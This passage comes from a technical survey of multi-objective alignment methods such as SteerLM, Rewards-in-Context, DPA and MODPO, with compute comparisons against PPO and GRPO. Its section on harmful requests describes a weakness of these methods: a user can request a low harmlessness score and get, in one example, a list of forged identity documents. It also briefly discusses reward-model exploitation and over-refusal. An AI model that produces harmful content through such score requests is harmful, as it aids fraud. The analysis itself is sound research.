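All four scores remain above the base model's, but harmlessness is about a quarter lower than with two vectors. Adding psychological support without honesty also makes the model less honest than the base model. A developer who adds an objective therefore has to retest the old ones.

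**Untested weightings.** A model that accepts any weighting has more settings than anyone can test. Ren and colleagues evaluated their five-objective ranking model at 11 of the 1,001 weightings on a grid with steps of 0.1. Training also includes fewer extreme weightings as objectives are added. If all weightings are equally likely, the chance that some objective gets more than 0.9 of the weight is $n \times 0.1^{\,n-1}$ for $n$ objectives, which is 20% for two and 0.05% for five. A user who wants a five-objective model to focus almost entirely on safety would therefore be choosing a weighting that was rare in training. Lowering $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ makes extreme weightings more common in training but leaves less training for the others.

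Models can sometimes handle conditions that were absent from their training. The MCDPO model trained only on conflicting pairs reached its 77% average under the condition "win on everything", which never appeared in its training data. That data did include wins on each objective separately, so the result is weaker evidence about weightings far from the training range.

### Measuring steerability

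Hypervolume does not measure steerability, which is how reliably a change in the weights changes the model's behavior in the intended direction. Suppose a model scores (5, 1) on two objectives with weights of (0.9, 0.1), and (1, 5) with the weights reversed. Swapping the two outputs leaves the hypervolume unchanged, but the model then favors the objective with the smaller weight in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues use the inner product, the average of $\sum_i w_i J_i$ over the tested weightings, where $J_i$ is the score on objective $i$. In the example, it falls from 4.6 to 1.4 after the swap. But it also rises with overall quality, so a model that scored 5 on both objectives at every weighting would get 5.0 even though the weighting had no effect. Panacea's inner products with DPO were 0.639 and 0.653, compared with 0.632 and 0.641 for soups, and differences this small could come from slightly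 better accuracy alone.

Two other metrics measure how evenly the results are spaced, with lower values being better. Clustered results can score well because the gaps between neighboring results are small. On Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, soups scored much better than Panacea on both metrics despite their far lower hypervolume.

A more direct test varies one weight at a time and records whether the matching score rises, how steadily, and over what range. Liang and colleagues came close to this by testing 25 combinations of coefficients, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5 for each objective. Both scores moved smoothly in the intended directions.

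## Supervised fine-tuning conditioned on reward scores

COS-DPO and Panacea train one model to follow any weighting, but they learn from preference pairs. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning learns from single responses. A developer scores every recorded response on each objective, adds the scores to the prompt, and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce that response. At inference, the prompt contains the scores the user wants.

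### What the model learns from scores

If $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ is the list of scores for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{r}(x,y))\big]$$

This loss needs no response pairs, reference model or $\beta$. DPO makes the worse response in a pair less likely, whereas this loss teaches the model what low scores mean by training it to produce a poor response when the prompt contains that response's scores.

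By Bayes' rule, a model that fitted the data perfectly would satisfy

$$\pi(y \mid x, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\; p(\mathbf{r} \mid x, y)}{p_{\text{data}}(\mathbf{r} \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ is how often the data answer $x$ with $y$. If every response has fixed scores, the model picks out the responses with the requested scores and gives them in their original proportions.

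This can produce compromises that a weighted sum does not favor. In the earlier home address example, the public office address scored 0.4 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the equally weighted policy gave it only 16% of the time. An ideal reward-conditioned model would give it every time a user requested 0.4 on both objectives. But if the user requested 1 on both, no response would qualify, and the formula would divide zero by zero. A real model's output would then depend on how the network generalizes.

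Unlike DPO, conditioning also needs scores that mean the same thing for every prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that if a reward model learned from comparisons, a reward of 4 on one prompt may not be better than a reward of 2 on another. They avoid the problem by training their reward model to predict human ratings from 0 to 4.

### SteerLM

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this idea to several attributes at once. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes its main steps. The developer trains an attribute prediction model on human ratings, uses it to score a larger set of responses, and then fine-tunes the language model on those responses with the predicted scores in the prompt.

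*HelpSteer* used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the predictor and trained it on nine labels from two datasets, HelpSteer and Open Assistant. The 70-billion-parameter main model was trained only on Open Assistant's responses, so the HelpSteer ratings influenced it only through the predictor.

At inference, the developers requested the top score of 4 on all five HelpSteer attributes. For their own models, Wang, Dong and colleagues lowered the requested complexity and verbosity scores to 2 because responses in the newer dataset are about three times as long, and they got better answers. The meaning of a requested score therefore depends on the dataset that defines it.

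### SteerLM 2.0

Supervised fine-tuning never checks whether the model's own responses earn the scores in the prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues added a further training stage to correct this. For requested attributes $a$, its target is

$$P(y \mid x, a) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ comes from an ordinary fine-tuned model and $P(a \mid x, y)$ from the reward model. The reward model outputs one number per attribute, so Wang, Dong and colleagues turn that number into a probability distribution over score levels. A response with a predicted score of 2 gets a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

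The target has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum, with $\log P(a \mid x, y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. This reward is highest when a response's scores match the requested scores, so it is lower for responses that score too high as well as those that score too low.

The new model $Q_\theta$ starts as a copy of the original SteerLM model $Q'$, and training minimizes the KL divergence from the target to $Q_\theta$. The original model generates ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response then gets two weights:

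$$u_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid x, a)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid x, a)}{Q'(y_i \mid x, a)}$$

Once each set of weights is scaled to sum to one, the update pushes the log-likelihood of response $i$ with strength $u_i - b_i$. At the start every $b_i$ is 0.1, so a response with $u_i = 0.25$ gets a push of +0.15 and one with $u_i = 0.02$ gets −0.08. Unlike plain conditioned fine-tuning, SteerLM 2.0 therefore makes some responses less likely under the same request. It also needs responses from the model itself, so it is not purely offline.

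Wang, Dong and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama 3 70B. Their iterative DPO and PPO runs used a fixed weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2 | 39.9 |
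| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2% | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 has the highest score on MT-Bench, whose prompts often combine several requirements, but Wang, Dong and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep. On the other three benchmarks, it scored slightly below ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The stage was added to make responses change with the requested scores, but the table can't show whether they do, because the researchers requested the same scores throughout: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

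### How Rewards-in-Context trains

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed Rewards-in-Context (RiC) to achieve good trade-offs between objectives, whereas SteerLM is not designed to reach the Pareto front.

In the offline stage, one reward model per objective scores every recorded response. RiC rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, rounds it to one decimal place and adds it to the prompt after a marker for that objective. The model then trains on all the responses, including those with low rewards. In the chat experiments, training took 20,000 steps of eight examples each, which is one pass through about 160,000 responses.

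Few of the recorded responses score near the front, so RiC adds an online stage in which the model generates more of them:

1. Draw 20,000 training prompts. For each one, request the maximum score on every objective except one, and a random score on the remaining objective.
2. Generate a response to each prompt and score it with the reward models.
3. Discard the response if it is at or below the 0.7 quantile on every objective. The 0.7 quantile is the score that 70% of responses do not exceed.
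4. Fine-tune on the remaining responses, labeled with the scores they earned and not those requested. Add some original data that passed the same filter.

Because of this stage, the full method is not purely offline. But it samples far less often than PPO, since the model generates one large batch per round and Yang and colleagues ran at most two rounds.

The filter is fairly loose because a response needs to beat the threshold on only one objective. If the rewards were independent and the responses had the same distribution as those used to set the thresholds, 51% of responses would pass with two objectives and 83% with five. The filter can also reject a balanced response and keep a lopsided one. A response at the 65th percentile for both helpfulness and harmlessness fails, while one at the 71st percentile for helpfulness and the 1st for harmlessness passes.

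*ParetoHqD* is more selective than RiC, which keeps poor responses in its offline stage because it needs them to teach the model what the scores mean. *ParetoHqD* fine-tunes on several small sets of responses near the Pareto front, producing models with different trade-offs, and then repeats the fine-tuning with responses those models generated.

### From weights to requested scores

A RiC user gives a weight $w_i$ for each objective $i$, and RiC converts these weights into target scores. Let $z_i$ be the score obtained on objective $i$, rescaled to range from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues derive the conversion by maximizing $\sum_i w_i z_i$ subject to $\|\mathbf{z}\|_p \le 1$, where $p$ sets the assumed shape of the front. They also assume that obtained scores rise linearly with requested ones.

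At $p = 2$, the assumed front for two objectives is a quarter circle, and the best targets are proportional to the weights. At $p = \infty$ it is a square, so every objective can reach its maximum at once and the weights have no effect. To restore their influence, Yang and colleagues lower the targets of objectives with small weights. With $n$ objectives, the rule they used in the main experiments is

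$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/n \\ n\,w_i & \text{if } w_i < 1/n \end{cases}$$

Suppose two objectives have weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The first weight is below one half, so the first objective's target is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, or 60% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. The second weight is above one half, so the second objective's target is the maximum. RiC's normalized scores run from about −4 to 4, so the target scores in the prompt are 0.8 for the first objective and 4.0 for the second. The table compares this rule with $p = 2$ and with a linear rule that sets $z_i = w_i$.

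| Rule | Scores requested at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | Scores requested at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.6 and 1.6 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| $p = 2$ | −0.8 and 3.4 | 1.7 and 1.7 |
| $p = \infty$ | 0.8 and 4.0 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

At equal weights, the linear rule sets average target scores for both objectives. This probably explains why it did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than the rules with $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$, which gave nearly identical fronts.

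None of these rules uses the front the model can reach, so a requested trade-off is optimal only if the assumed shape of the front is right. The $p = \infty$ rule also discards information when there are three or more objectives. For example, weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.35, 0.45) produce the same prompt because the rule treats all weights above one third alike.

Under linear scalarization, a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness and none on harmlessness is indifferent to harmlessness. RiC instead converts that weighting into a request for the lowest harmlessness score, −4, so it prompts the model to be harmful.

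### RiC's fronts and ablations

Yang and colleagues tested RiC on Llama-2 7B with two tasks. The chat task used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. The summarization task used Reddit posts, with two reward models for overall preference and one for faithfulness to the post. They measured average rewards on 2,000 test prompts. They ran MORLHF with weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on the first objective, and varied the weight in steps of 0.1 for RiC and for rewarded soups of PPO-trained models.

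RiC had the outermost Pareto front on all four pairs of objectives, which were helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humor, and faithfulness with each of two preference scores. It used about a tenth of MORLHF's GPU hours. RiC also beat MODPO on the two pairs where Yang and colleagues compared them. MODPO traded harmlessness against helpfulness as intended but failed to align preference and faithfulness in the summaries.

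RiC used only offline training for two of the four fronts, humor against helpfulness and the second preference score against faithfulness. So it did not always need its online stage to beat PPO.

The summarization results partly reflect different starting points, as Yang and colleagues themselves explain. RiC trained the base Llama model directly, while MORLHF and the soups started from a version that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. That step had raised the preference scores but lowered faithfulness, and PPO did not recover the loss. A MORLHF run starting from a model that had kept its faithfulness might have come closer to RiC. The fronts plot only reward, so they do not show how far each method moved from its starting model.

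With three objectives, RiC gave the most balanced scores at equal weights, and its front over 13 weightings was better than the soups' front. Models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters all produced usable fronts, which generally improved with size. RiC also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where offline training alone let users trade off an image's attractiveness against its compressibility.

In the ablations, most of the online stage's gain came from training on new responses, and the 0.7-quantile filter added only a little. Mixing in original data made no clear difference, though Yang and colleagues suggest it may keep training stable.

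### Directional Preference Alignment

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) criticizes SteerLM because users can request scores that no response can earn. For example, no summary of *Romeo and Juliet* can score 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and SteerLM's behavior is hard to predict when a user requests those scores. The paper's method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), puts a direction in the prompt instead of target scores. A direction such as (0.8, −0.6) gives each objective a weight, which is negative if the user wants less of it.

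For each prompt, DPA samples five directions and generates 16 responses for each. It keeps the response with the highest weighted sum of scores for that direction and fine-tunes the model to produce it given the prompt and direction. Suppose one response scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another scores 60 and 30. For the direction (1, 0), the first wins by 70 to 60. For the direction (0.8, −0.6), the second wins by 30 to 20. Some pairs of target scores are infeasible, but this can't happen with directions because one of the 16 responses is always the best for the given direction.

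DPA repeats this for four rounds, each time restarting from the same supervised model and using prompts that the generating model has not trained on. Unlike MO-ODPO, which also puts weights in the prompt, DPA trains only on the winning response and does not lower the probability of the others. The first round needs a model that can already vary its responses, so Wang, Lin and colleagues used a SteerLM model.

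On Mistral-7B, DPA's Pareto front for helpfulness and verbosity lay beyond SteerLM's and beyond the single point of Zephyr-β, a DPO model with the same supervised starting point. Each round extended the front further. The test favored DPA in two ways. First, the reward model that picked DPA's training responses also supplied the test scores. Second, Wang, Lin and colleagues chose SteerLM's requests by pairing each of five verbosity levels with the highest helpfulness score found anywhere in the training data. Many test prompts probably had no response with that combination, so SteerLM faced the problem described in their paper.

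GPT-4 Turbo's judgments on AlpacaEval 2.0 were less favorable to DPA, which still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rank responses differently. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same trade-off with the same reward model, but also measures how often a model assigns a higher likelihood to the preferred response in held-out pairs, which does not depend on the reward model's scores.

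### Further comparisons with DPO-style methods

In Agnihotri and colleagues' 2025 tests of MOPO, RiC matched or beat MODPO on every helpfulness and harmlessness score. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' result but supports it only weakly, because the MODPO settings included an extra PPO step.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, tested whether the form of the label matters. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF prompts with labels such as "Harmless and very helpful", and compared it with their own version of SteerLM, which used numbers for the same judgments. In both cases the model repeatedly generated new responses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled them.

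With text labels, the number of harmless and very helpful responses rose by 49% and harmful ones fell by half. With numerical labels, the model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for instance by declining to answer or giving an unrelated reply. After 20 rounds, the text-label model gave fewer harmful responses than a released DPO model and performed almost as well overall. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo judged both the training and test responses, the result may partly reflect its preferences.

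In a toxicity experiment on GPT-2 Large, replacing special tokens for five toxicity levels with words such as "nontoxic" lowered the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 samples from 0.148 to 0.082. But longer free-form comments did not improve summaries, and GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

*UC-MOA* (2025) also avoids numbers in the prompt, which it describes as a source of reasoning errors. It assigns a token to each utility function in a fixed set. Each function combines the reward scores into one value that rises with every score. The function need not be a weighted sum, so it could favor a compromise like the public office address. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, no other policy gives a better distribution of rewards than the policy the chosen token selects. Users can choose only the trade-offs that have a token.

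### Rare combinations and weak control

RiC usually requests scores at or beyond the edge of its data. If rewards followed a normal distribution, about one response in 32,000 would score 4 or more on one objective, or about five responses in the HH-RLHF training set. If the rewards were also independent, one in a billion would score that high on two, yet RiC requests 4 on both whenever the weights are equal. Its fronts show that such excessive requests can still produce good responses. Yang and colleagues also found, in tests with one reward, that requesting higher scores produces higher scores. Users can therefore raise or lower the scores by changing the numbers in the prompt, but the model can't be expected to match those numbers.

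Correlated objectives make extrapolation harder. Yang and colleagues tried RiC on two similar preference rewards (correlation 0.60) and on verbosity and complexity (correlation 0.35), and neither pair gave a clear front. They suggest that the model follows one reward and ignores the other. Under a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.60, responses that score 4 on one reward average 2.4 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A request for 4 and −4 therefore asks for a second score eight standard deviations below that average.

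The same concern applies to SteerLM's attributes. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the data contain few examples that would teach a model to vary one without the other. Verbosity should be much easier to control separately, because its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06.

A model may also ignore a feasible request. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar problem in general terms. A language model that receives no label has to infer from the preceding text what kind of document it is continuing. In the training data, the scores always agree with the response, so the first few words of a helpful answer already reveal most of what the helpfulness score would. The model therefore gains little from relying on the score.

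Castillo and colleagues address this during pretraining. They splice together segments of different documents, so the earlier text poorly predicts what follows, and feed descriptions of the coming segment through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering in comparable models. The descriptions cover features such as topic and style rather than reward scores, and the method requires training from scratch, so it is not a simple fix for RiC.

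### Requests for harmful responses

Teaching a model what low scores mean also teaches it to produce low-scoring responses on request. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could ask for harmful scores, and say that every conditional training method has this problem. In one of their examples, a user wants a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model listed the forged documents needed. With equal weights, it described an ordinary job application, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it responded that it did not understand the question.

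Yang and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters. A developer who runs the model as a service could also prevent users from changing the harmlessness score and remove any score markers from their text. Neither measure helps once the model's parameters are public, because anyone can then write the whole prompt. DPO also leaves harmful abilities in the model, but it makes the rejected responses less likely and does not attach them to a label that a user can request. A developer could leave the most harmful responses out of the training data, but the model would then have fewer examples of what a low harmlessness score means.

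## Compute cost compared with multi-objective PPO

RiC used about a tenth of MORLHF's GPU hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran). Part of this reduction comes from avoiding PPO, and part comes from training one model instead of MORLHF's five. MODPO also avoids PPO, but it still needs a separate model for every weighting. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train one model for all weightings, so the second part of the reduction doesn't depend on avoiding PPO.

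### Where the compute goes

For $M$ policy training runs, the total cost is roughly

$$C = C_{\text{reward}} + M\,(C_{\text{sample}} + C_{\text{update}})$$

Here $C_{\text{reward}}$ is the compute used to train the reward models, which all runs share. Within each run, $C_{\text{sample}}$ covers generating and scoring new responses, and $C_{\text{update}}$ covers updating the model's parameters. The formula omits memory, which determines how many GPUs a run occupies. The table shows what each method needs for $n$ objectives and $m$ weightings.

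| Method | Reward models | Sampling during training | Models in memory | Policy training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF with PPO | $n$ | Throughout | $n+3$ | $m$ |
| Rewarded soups | $n$ | Throughout | 4 | $n$ |
| DPO loss weighting | None | None | 2 | $m$ |
| MODPO | $n-1$ | None | 2, with stored margins | $m$ |
| DPO soups | None | None | 2 | $n$ |
| COS-DPO | None | None | 2 | 1 |
| RiC | $n$ | One batch per online round | 1 while fine-tuning | 1 |

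Sampling often takes more GPU time than the updates because it needs a new pass through the network for every token. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that 200 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model took 33.0 GPU hours for sampling and 15.1 for updates. Removing the sampling would reduce the GPU hours for such a run by a factor of 3.2.

Offline methods also usually need less compute for each update. They have no critic to train, and Yang and colleagues had PPO pass over each batch of responses four times, whereas RiC's offline stage passes over its data once. RACO loses part of this saving because it computes a separate gradient for each objective. Dropping the reference model reduces compute further. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 17.3 GPU hours with DPO and 12.7 with SimPO, which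 has no reference model.

The memory difference is large when every parameter is trainable. In a common setup with the Adam optimizer, a trained model takes about 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2. With 7 billion parameters per model, PPO on two objectives needs about 266 gigabytes for two trained and three frozen models, not counting the memory used to process text. DPO needs about 126 gigabytes for one trained and one frozen model. LoRA removes most of this gap, because the policy and the reference model can share one set of frozen weights and only the small added matrices need optimizer memory. Reward models can also be much smaller than the policy. Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large models, which have under a billion parameters, to score helpfulness and harmlessness.

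### MODPO's saving per model

Zhou and colleagues measured the GPU hours needed to train one 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on A100 GPUs:

| Task | MODPO | MORLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | 4.0 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 | 3.6 |

Both methods need a new run for each weighting, so the ratio of their GPU hours stays the same however many weightings the developer wants. The six weightings in the safety experiments take 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. The 24 hours include training the margin model, which is also one of the six policies and takes about as much compute to train as the others.

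The per-model figures also give a rough idea of how much compute other approaches would need on the safety task. The estimates below assume that every DPO-style run takes 4 hours and every PPO run takes 13.8 hours.

| Approach | Runs for six weightings | Estimated GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 6 with PPO | 83 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 with PPO | 28 |
| MODPO | 6 DPO-style | 24 |
| DPO soups | 2 DPO-style | 8 |
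| COS-DPO | 1 DPO-style | 4 |

MODPO would need 44 hours for eleven weightings, while rewarded soups would still need 28. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore does not guarantee lower compute use if users want many different trade-offs.

### RiC's saving, split in two

Yang and colleagues compared total training costs for two rewards, with five weightings for MORLHF:

| Method | GPU hours | Share of MORLHF |
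|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 1,477.1 | 100% |
| Rewarded soups | 622.7 | 42% |
| RiC, offline only | 54.0 | 4% |
| RiC, one online round | 103.6 | 7% |
| RiC, two online rounds | 153.2 | 10% |

These totals give an estimate of the hours needed for a single PPO run. MORLHF needed five runs and rewarded soups needed two, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. The three extra runs account for the difference of 854 hours, or about 285 hours each. Subtracting the PPO runs from either total leaves 53 hours for the initial fine-tuning, which is consistent with the 54 hours RiC's offline stage took for the same number of steps.

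One PPO-trained model would therefore have taken about 338 hours, including the initial fine-tuning. Training one model instead of five cuts the training time by a factor of 4.4. Replacing PPO with RiC cuts it by a further factor of 6.3 if training is purely offline, or 2.2 with two online rounds. Most of the full method's tenfold reduction thus comes from training fewer models.

Even the limited sampling in the online rounds takes a lot of compute. Each round adds 49.6 hours, of which the 4,000 fine-tuning steps should take about 11, judging by the offline stage. Generating and scoring 20,000 responses therefore probably took most of the other 39.

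*ParetoHqD* reports a similar ordering on the same kind of task: 2,273 GPU hours for MORLHF with five weightings, 924 for rewarded soups and 56 for its own method. It reports using 42% as much compute as RiC, which implies about 132 GPU hours for RiC, a seventeenth of MORLHF's total. Each additional weighting needs a separate model but takes only about 0.56 GPU hours, because the model trains on a small, selected dataset. *UC-MOA* also finds that RiC uses much less compute than MORLHF and rewarded soups, and that its own method uses even less.

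### Why hours from different papers do not compare

A PPO run took 14 GPU hours in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments and about 285 in Yang and colleagues' chat experiments, although both trained 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA. Zhou and colleagues used A100s and a subset of 10,000 examples. Yang and colleagues used older V100s, loaded the model in 8-bit precision and had a dataset of 160,000 responses. Yang and colleagues' totals also appear to include the initial fine-tuning, while Zhou and colleagues started the safety runs from an existing model.

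MODPO's 24 hours for six weightings, against RiC's 153, therefore do not show that MODPO needs less compute. Dividing each figure by its own PPO baseline would help correct for differences in hardware, but not for differences in the length of the PPO run, which each team chose.

Agnihotri and colleagues report running times of 5.1 hours for RLHF and 5.7 for MODPO, each on three workers. This seems to contradict the usual ranking, but the MODPO figure includes the PPO step they added, so it is not the running time of the offline method. RiC took 3.4 hours on two workers, which had more memory each. RLHF used 2.3 times as many worker-hours as RiC.

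### What the counts leave out

Zhou and colleagues used public reward models for their question-answering runs, and Yang and colleagues used them for all of their runs. A developer with an unusual objective, such as compliance with a company's own policy, would have to train one. This training is done once regardless of the number of weightings, so it matters most when there are few.

Before training, RiC scores its 160,000 recorded responses on both objectives, which takes 320,000 evaluations. MODPO needs about 20,000 evaluations for each margin reward on 10,000 pairs. Scoring takes little compute with small reward models, but with a reward model as large as the policy, it would be a noticeable part of RiC's offline compute.

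PPO has more settings to tune than DPO, including the clipping range and several for the critic. The published GPU hours cover the final runs but not the failed attempts before them. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on teaching models to correct themselves, is an exception and lists pilot runs of 146 GPU hours for DPO and 286 for GRPO. Each is 12% of that method's main run, so including them doesn't change the ratio between the two methods. If PPO needs more attempts than DPO, the published figures understate how much compute DPO saves.

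Offline training uses preference data whose responses were sampled earlier, and someone else may have done that work, as with the BeaverTails data that Zhou and colleagues used. A developer whose own model did not produce those responses might want new pairs. Collecting 10,000 pairs would require 20,000 new responses plus human or automatic judgments, and GPU hours do not include the cost of human annotators. All the weightings can share one dataset, whereas each PPO run generates its own responses.

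A method that needs little compute for training can need a lot at inference. Zhou and colleagues tested best-of-$n$, which requires no policy training. It samples $n$ responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest weighted reward. They used 64 or 128 samples per prompt, and this sampling has to be repeated for every request.

### The reinforcement learning baseline since 2024

The MORLHF figures come from PPO methods of 2023 and 2024. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that open-source developers have since largely abandoned critics in favor of GRPO. Within a group of responses to one prompt, GRPO sets the advantage of response $i$ to

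$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. With several objectives, $r_i$ can be the weighted sum. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) trains one reward model that scores every objective and feeds the combined score to GRPO. That setup needs three models in memory for two objectives, where PPO with separate reward models needs five.

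GRPO removes the compute needed for a critic but still has to sample responses, and it does not always need less compute than PPO to reach the same result. Wei and colleagues compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs on control problems, mathematics and computer-terminal tasks. PPO generally performed better when each update used few responses. On mathematics, GRPO outperformed a PPO version that relied heavily on its critic once updates used about 1,000 responses, but it only matched versions that relied on the critic less. Once the two methods performed equally well, GRPO needed less compute. A critic can therefore still be worth the extra compute when updates use few responses, though none of these tasks involved conflicting human preferences.

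Two papers from 2026 each report the compute used for DPO and GRPO. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* used a 27-billion-parameter model. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* trained models with LoRA on extraction tasks, where GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs.

| Source | GPUs | DPO, GPU hours | GRPO, GPU hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lifted State Policy Optimization* | A100 | 1,218 | 2,386 | 2.0 |
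| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | H100 | 33 | 160–320 | 5–10 |

MODPO's ratio of about 3.5 falls between these, so avoiding reinforcement learning still seems to save compute on a single model when the alternative is GRPO rather than PPO. However, the range is wide, and neither paper trained a model on several weighted objectives. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* lists the same peak memory for DPO and GRPO, 57.7 gigabytes, so DPO saved only time there.

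The compute ratio is hard to estimate from figures that each cover only one method. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates 152 GPU hours for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, almost nine times the 17.3 hours for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the GRPO run used faster H200 GPUs and a different task. It also generated about 460,000 responses over 900 steps, and a shorter run would have made the gap much smaller.

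Training fewer models is now a less secure advantage, because reinforcement learning can do it too. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a single model that receives the weights in its prompt. Its method, MOC, raises the weighted reward while penalizing average rewards that deviate too far from the requested weights. Balancing these aims with MGDA would normally require a backward pass for each objective and another for the penalty. MOC instead calculates the balance from the advantages that PPO already computes. He, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for eleven weightings on one A6000 GPU, using LoRA and 8-bit precision.

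They describe the compute needed for training as comparable to that of RLHF with one objective. If that also held in Yang and colleagues' setup, and learning all the weightings took no extra steps, PPO would need about 338 GPU hours instead of 1,477. PPO would then use 2.2 times as many GPU hours as RiC with two online rounds, instead of ten times as many.

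## How close offline methods come to the fronts of reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO's fronts matched or beat those of MORLHF, which would mean that MODPO saves compute without offering worse trade-offs. But the finding rests on their own PPO runs, and newer reinforcement learning methods have since produced much better fronts than the usual MORLHF baseline.

### What a fair comparison needs

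At a given weighting, MODPO and MORLHF share an optimum, which no policy can beat on weighted reward minus the KL penalty. If an offline model earns a higher weighted reward than a PPO model at no greater KL divergence, as scored by the reward models that PPO trained on, the PPO run must have stopped short of its optimum, and a better run could have matched the offline model. On rewards that PPO did not train on, an offline model can also win because PPO exploited errors in its reward models. These two causes need different remedies, so a comparison needs a judge that neither method trained on.

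The KL divergence has to match because a model can gain more reward by moving further from the reference model. If a reward is normally distributed over the reference model's responses, the largest possible average gain at a divergence of $K$ is $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. A model at a divergence of 8 can therefore gain 4 standard deviations, twice as much as a model at 2. Using the same $\beta$ for both methods does not guarantee equal divergence, because either may stop before its optimum.

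Both methods should also learn from the same labels, with reward models of similar quality and the same tuning effort. PPO has more settings to tune, so if a team tunes its own offline method carefully but runs PPO with default settings, the comparison will tend to favor the offline method.

Hypervolumes are comparable only if each method uses the same number of weightings. Suppose every model lies exactly on a front shaped like a quarter circle of radius 1, with the reference point at the center. Models at weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 cover an area of 0.67, while models at eleven evenly spaced weights cover 0.74. The second hypervolume is 11% higher, although the front is the same.

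### MODPO and MORLHF on safety

In their main safety test, Zhou and colleagues used two existing reward models as the true rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The BeaverTails team had trained both on its full dataset. Zhou and colleagues used these models to relabel a subset of 10,000 examples, of which 8,000 were for training and 500 for testing. MODPO and MORLHF both started from the Alpaca-7B reproduction and learned from the new labels, and the same two reward models then scored their responses. This setup removes human noise from the comparison. It also prevents MORLHF from gaining by exploiting errors in its own reward models, because the scoring models do not share those errors.

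At $\beta = 0.1$, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, with about the same reward for a given KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO had a clearer lead but moved slightly further from the reference model. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. MODPO also beat DPO soups at both settings.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that MORLHF did well on harmlessness because a model can become harmless simply by refusing. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and refusals are easier to sample by chance than detailed, helpful answers. They did not test this explanation, for example by counting refusals, but later studies have found a similar pattern.

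MORLHF estimated harmlessness with an explicit reward model, and MODPO with an implicit one. MODPO did about equally well with either kind, so this difference probably did not decide the result. But MODPO's margin model has to be accurate only on recorded responses, while PPO needs a reward model that is accurate on new ones.

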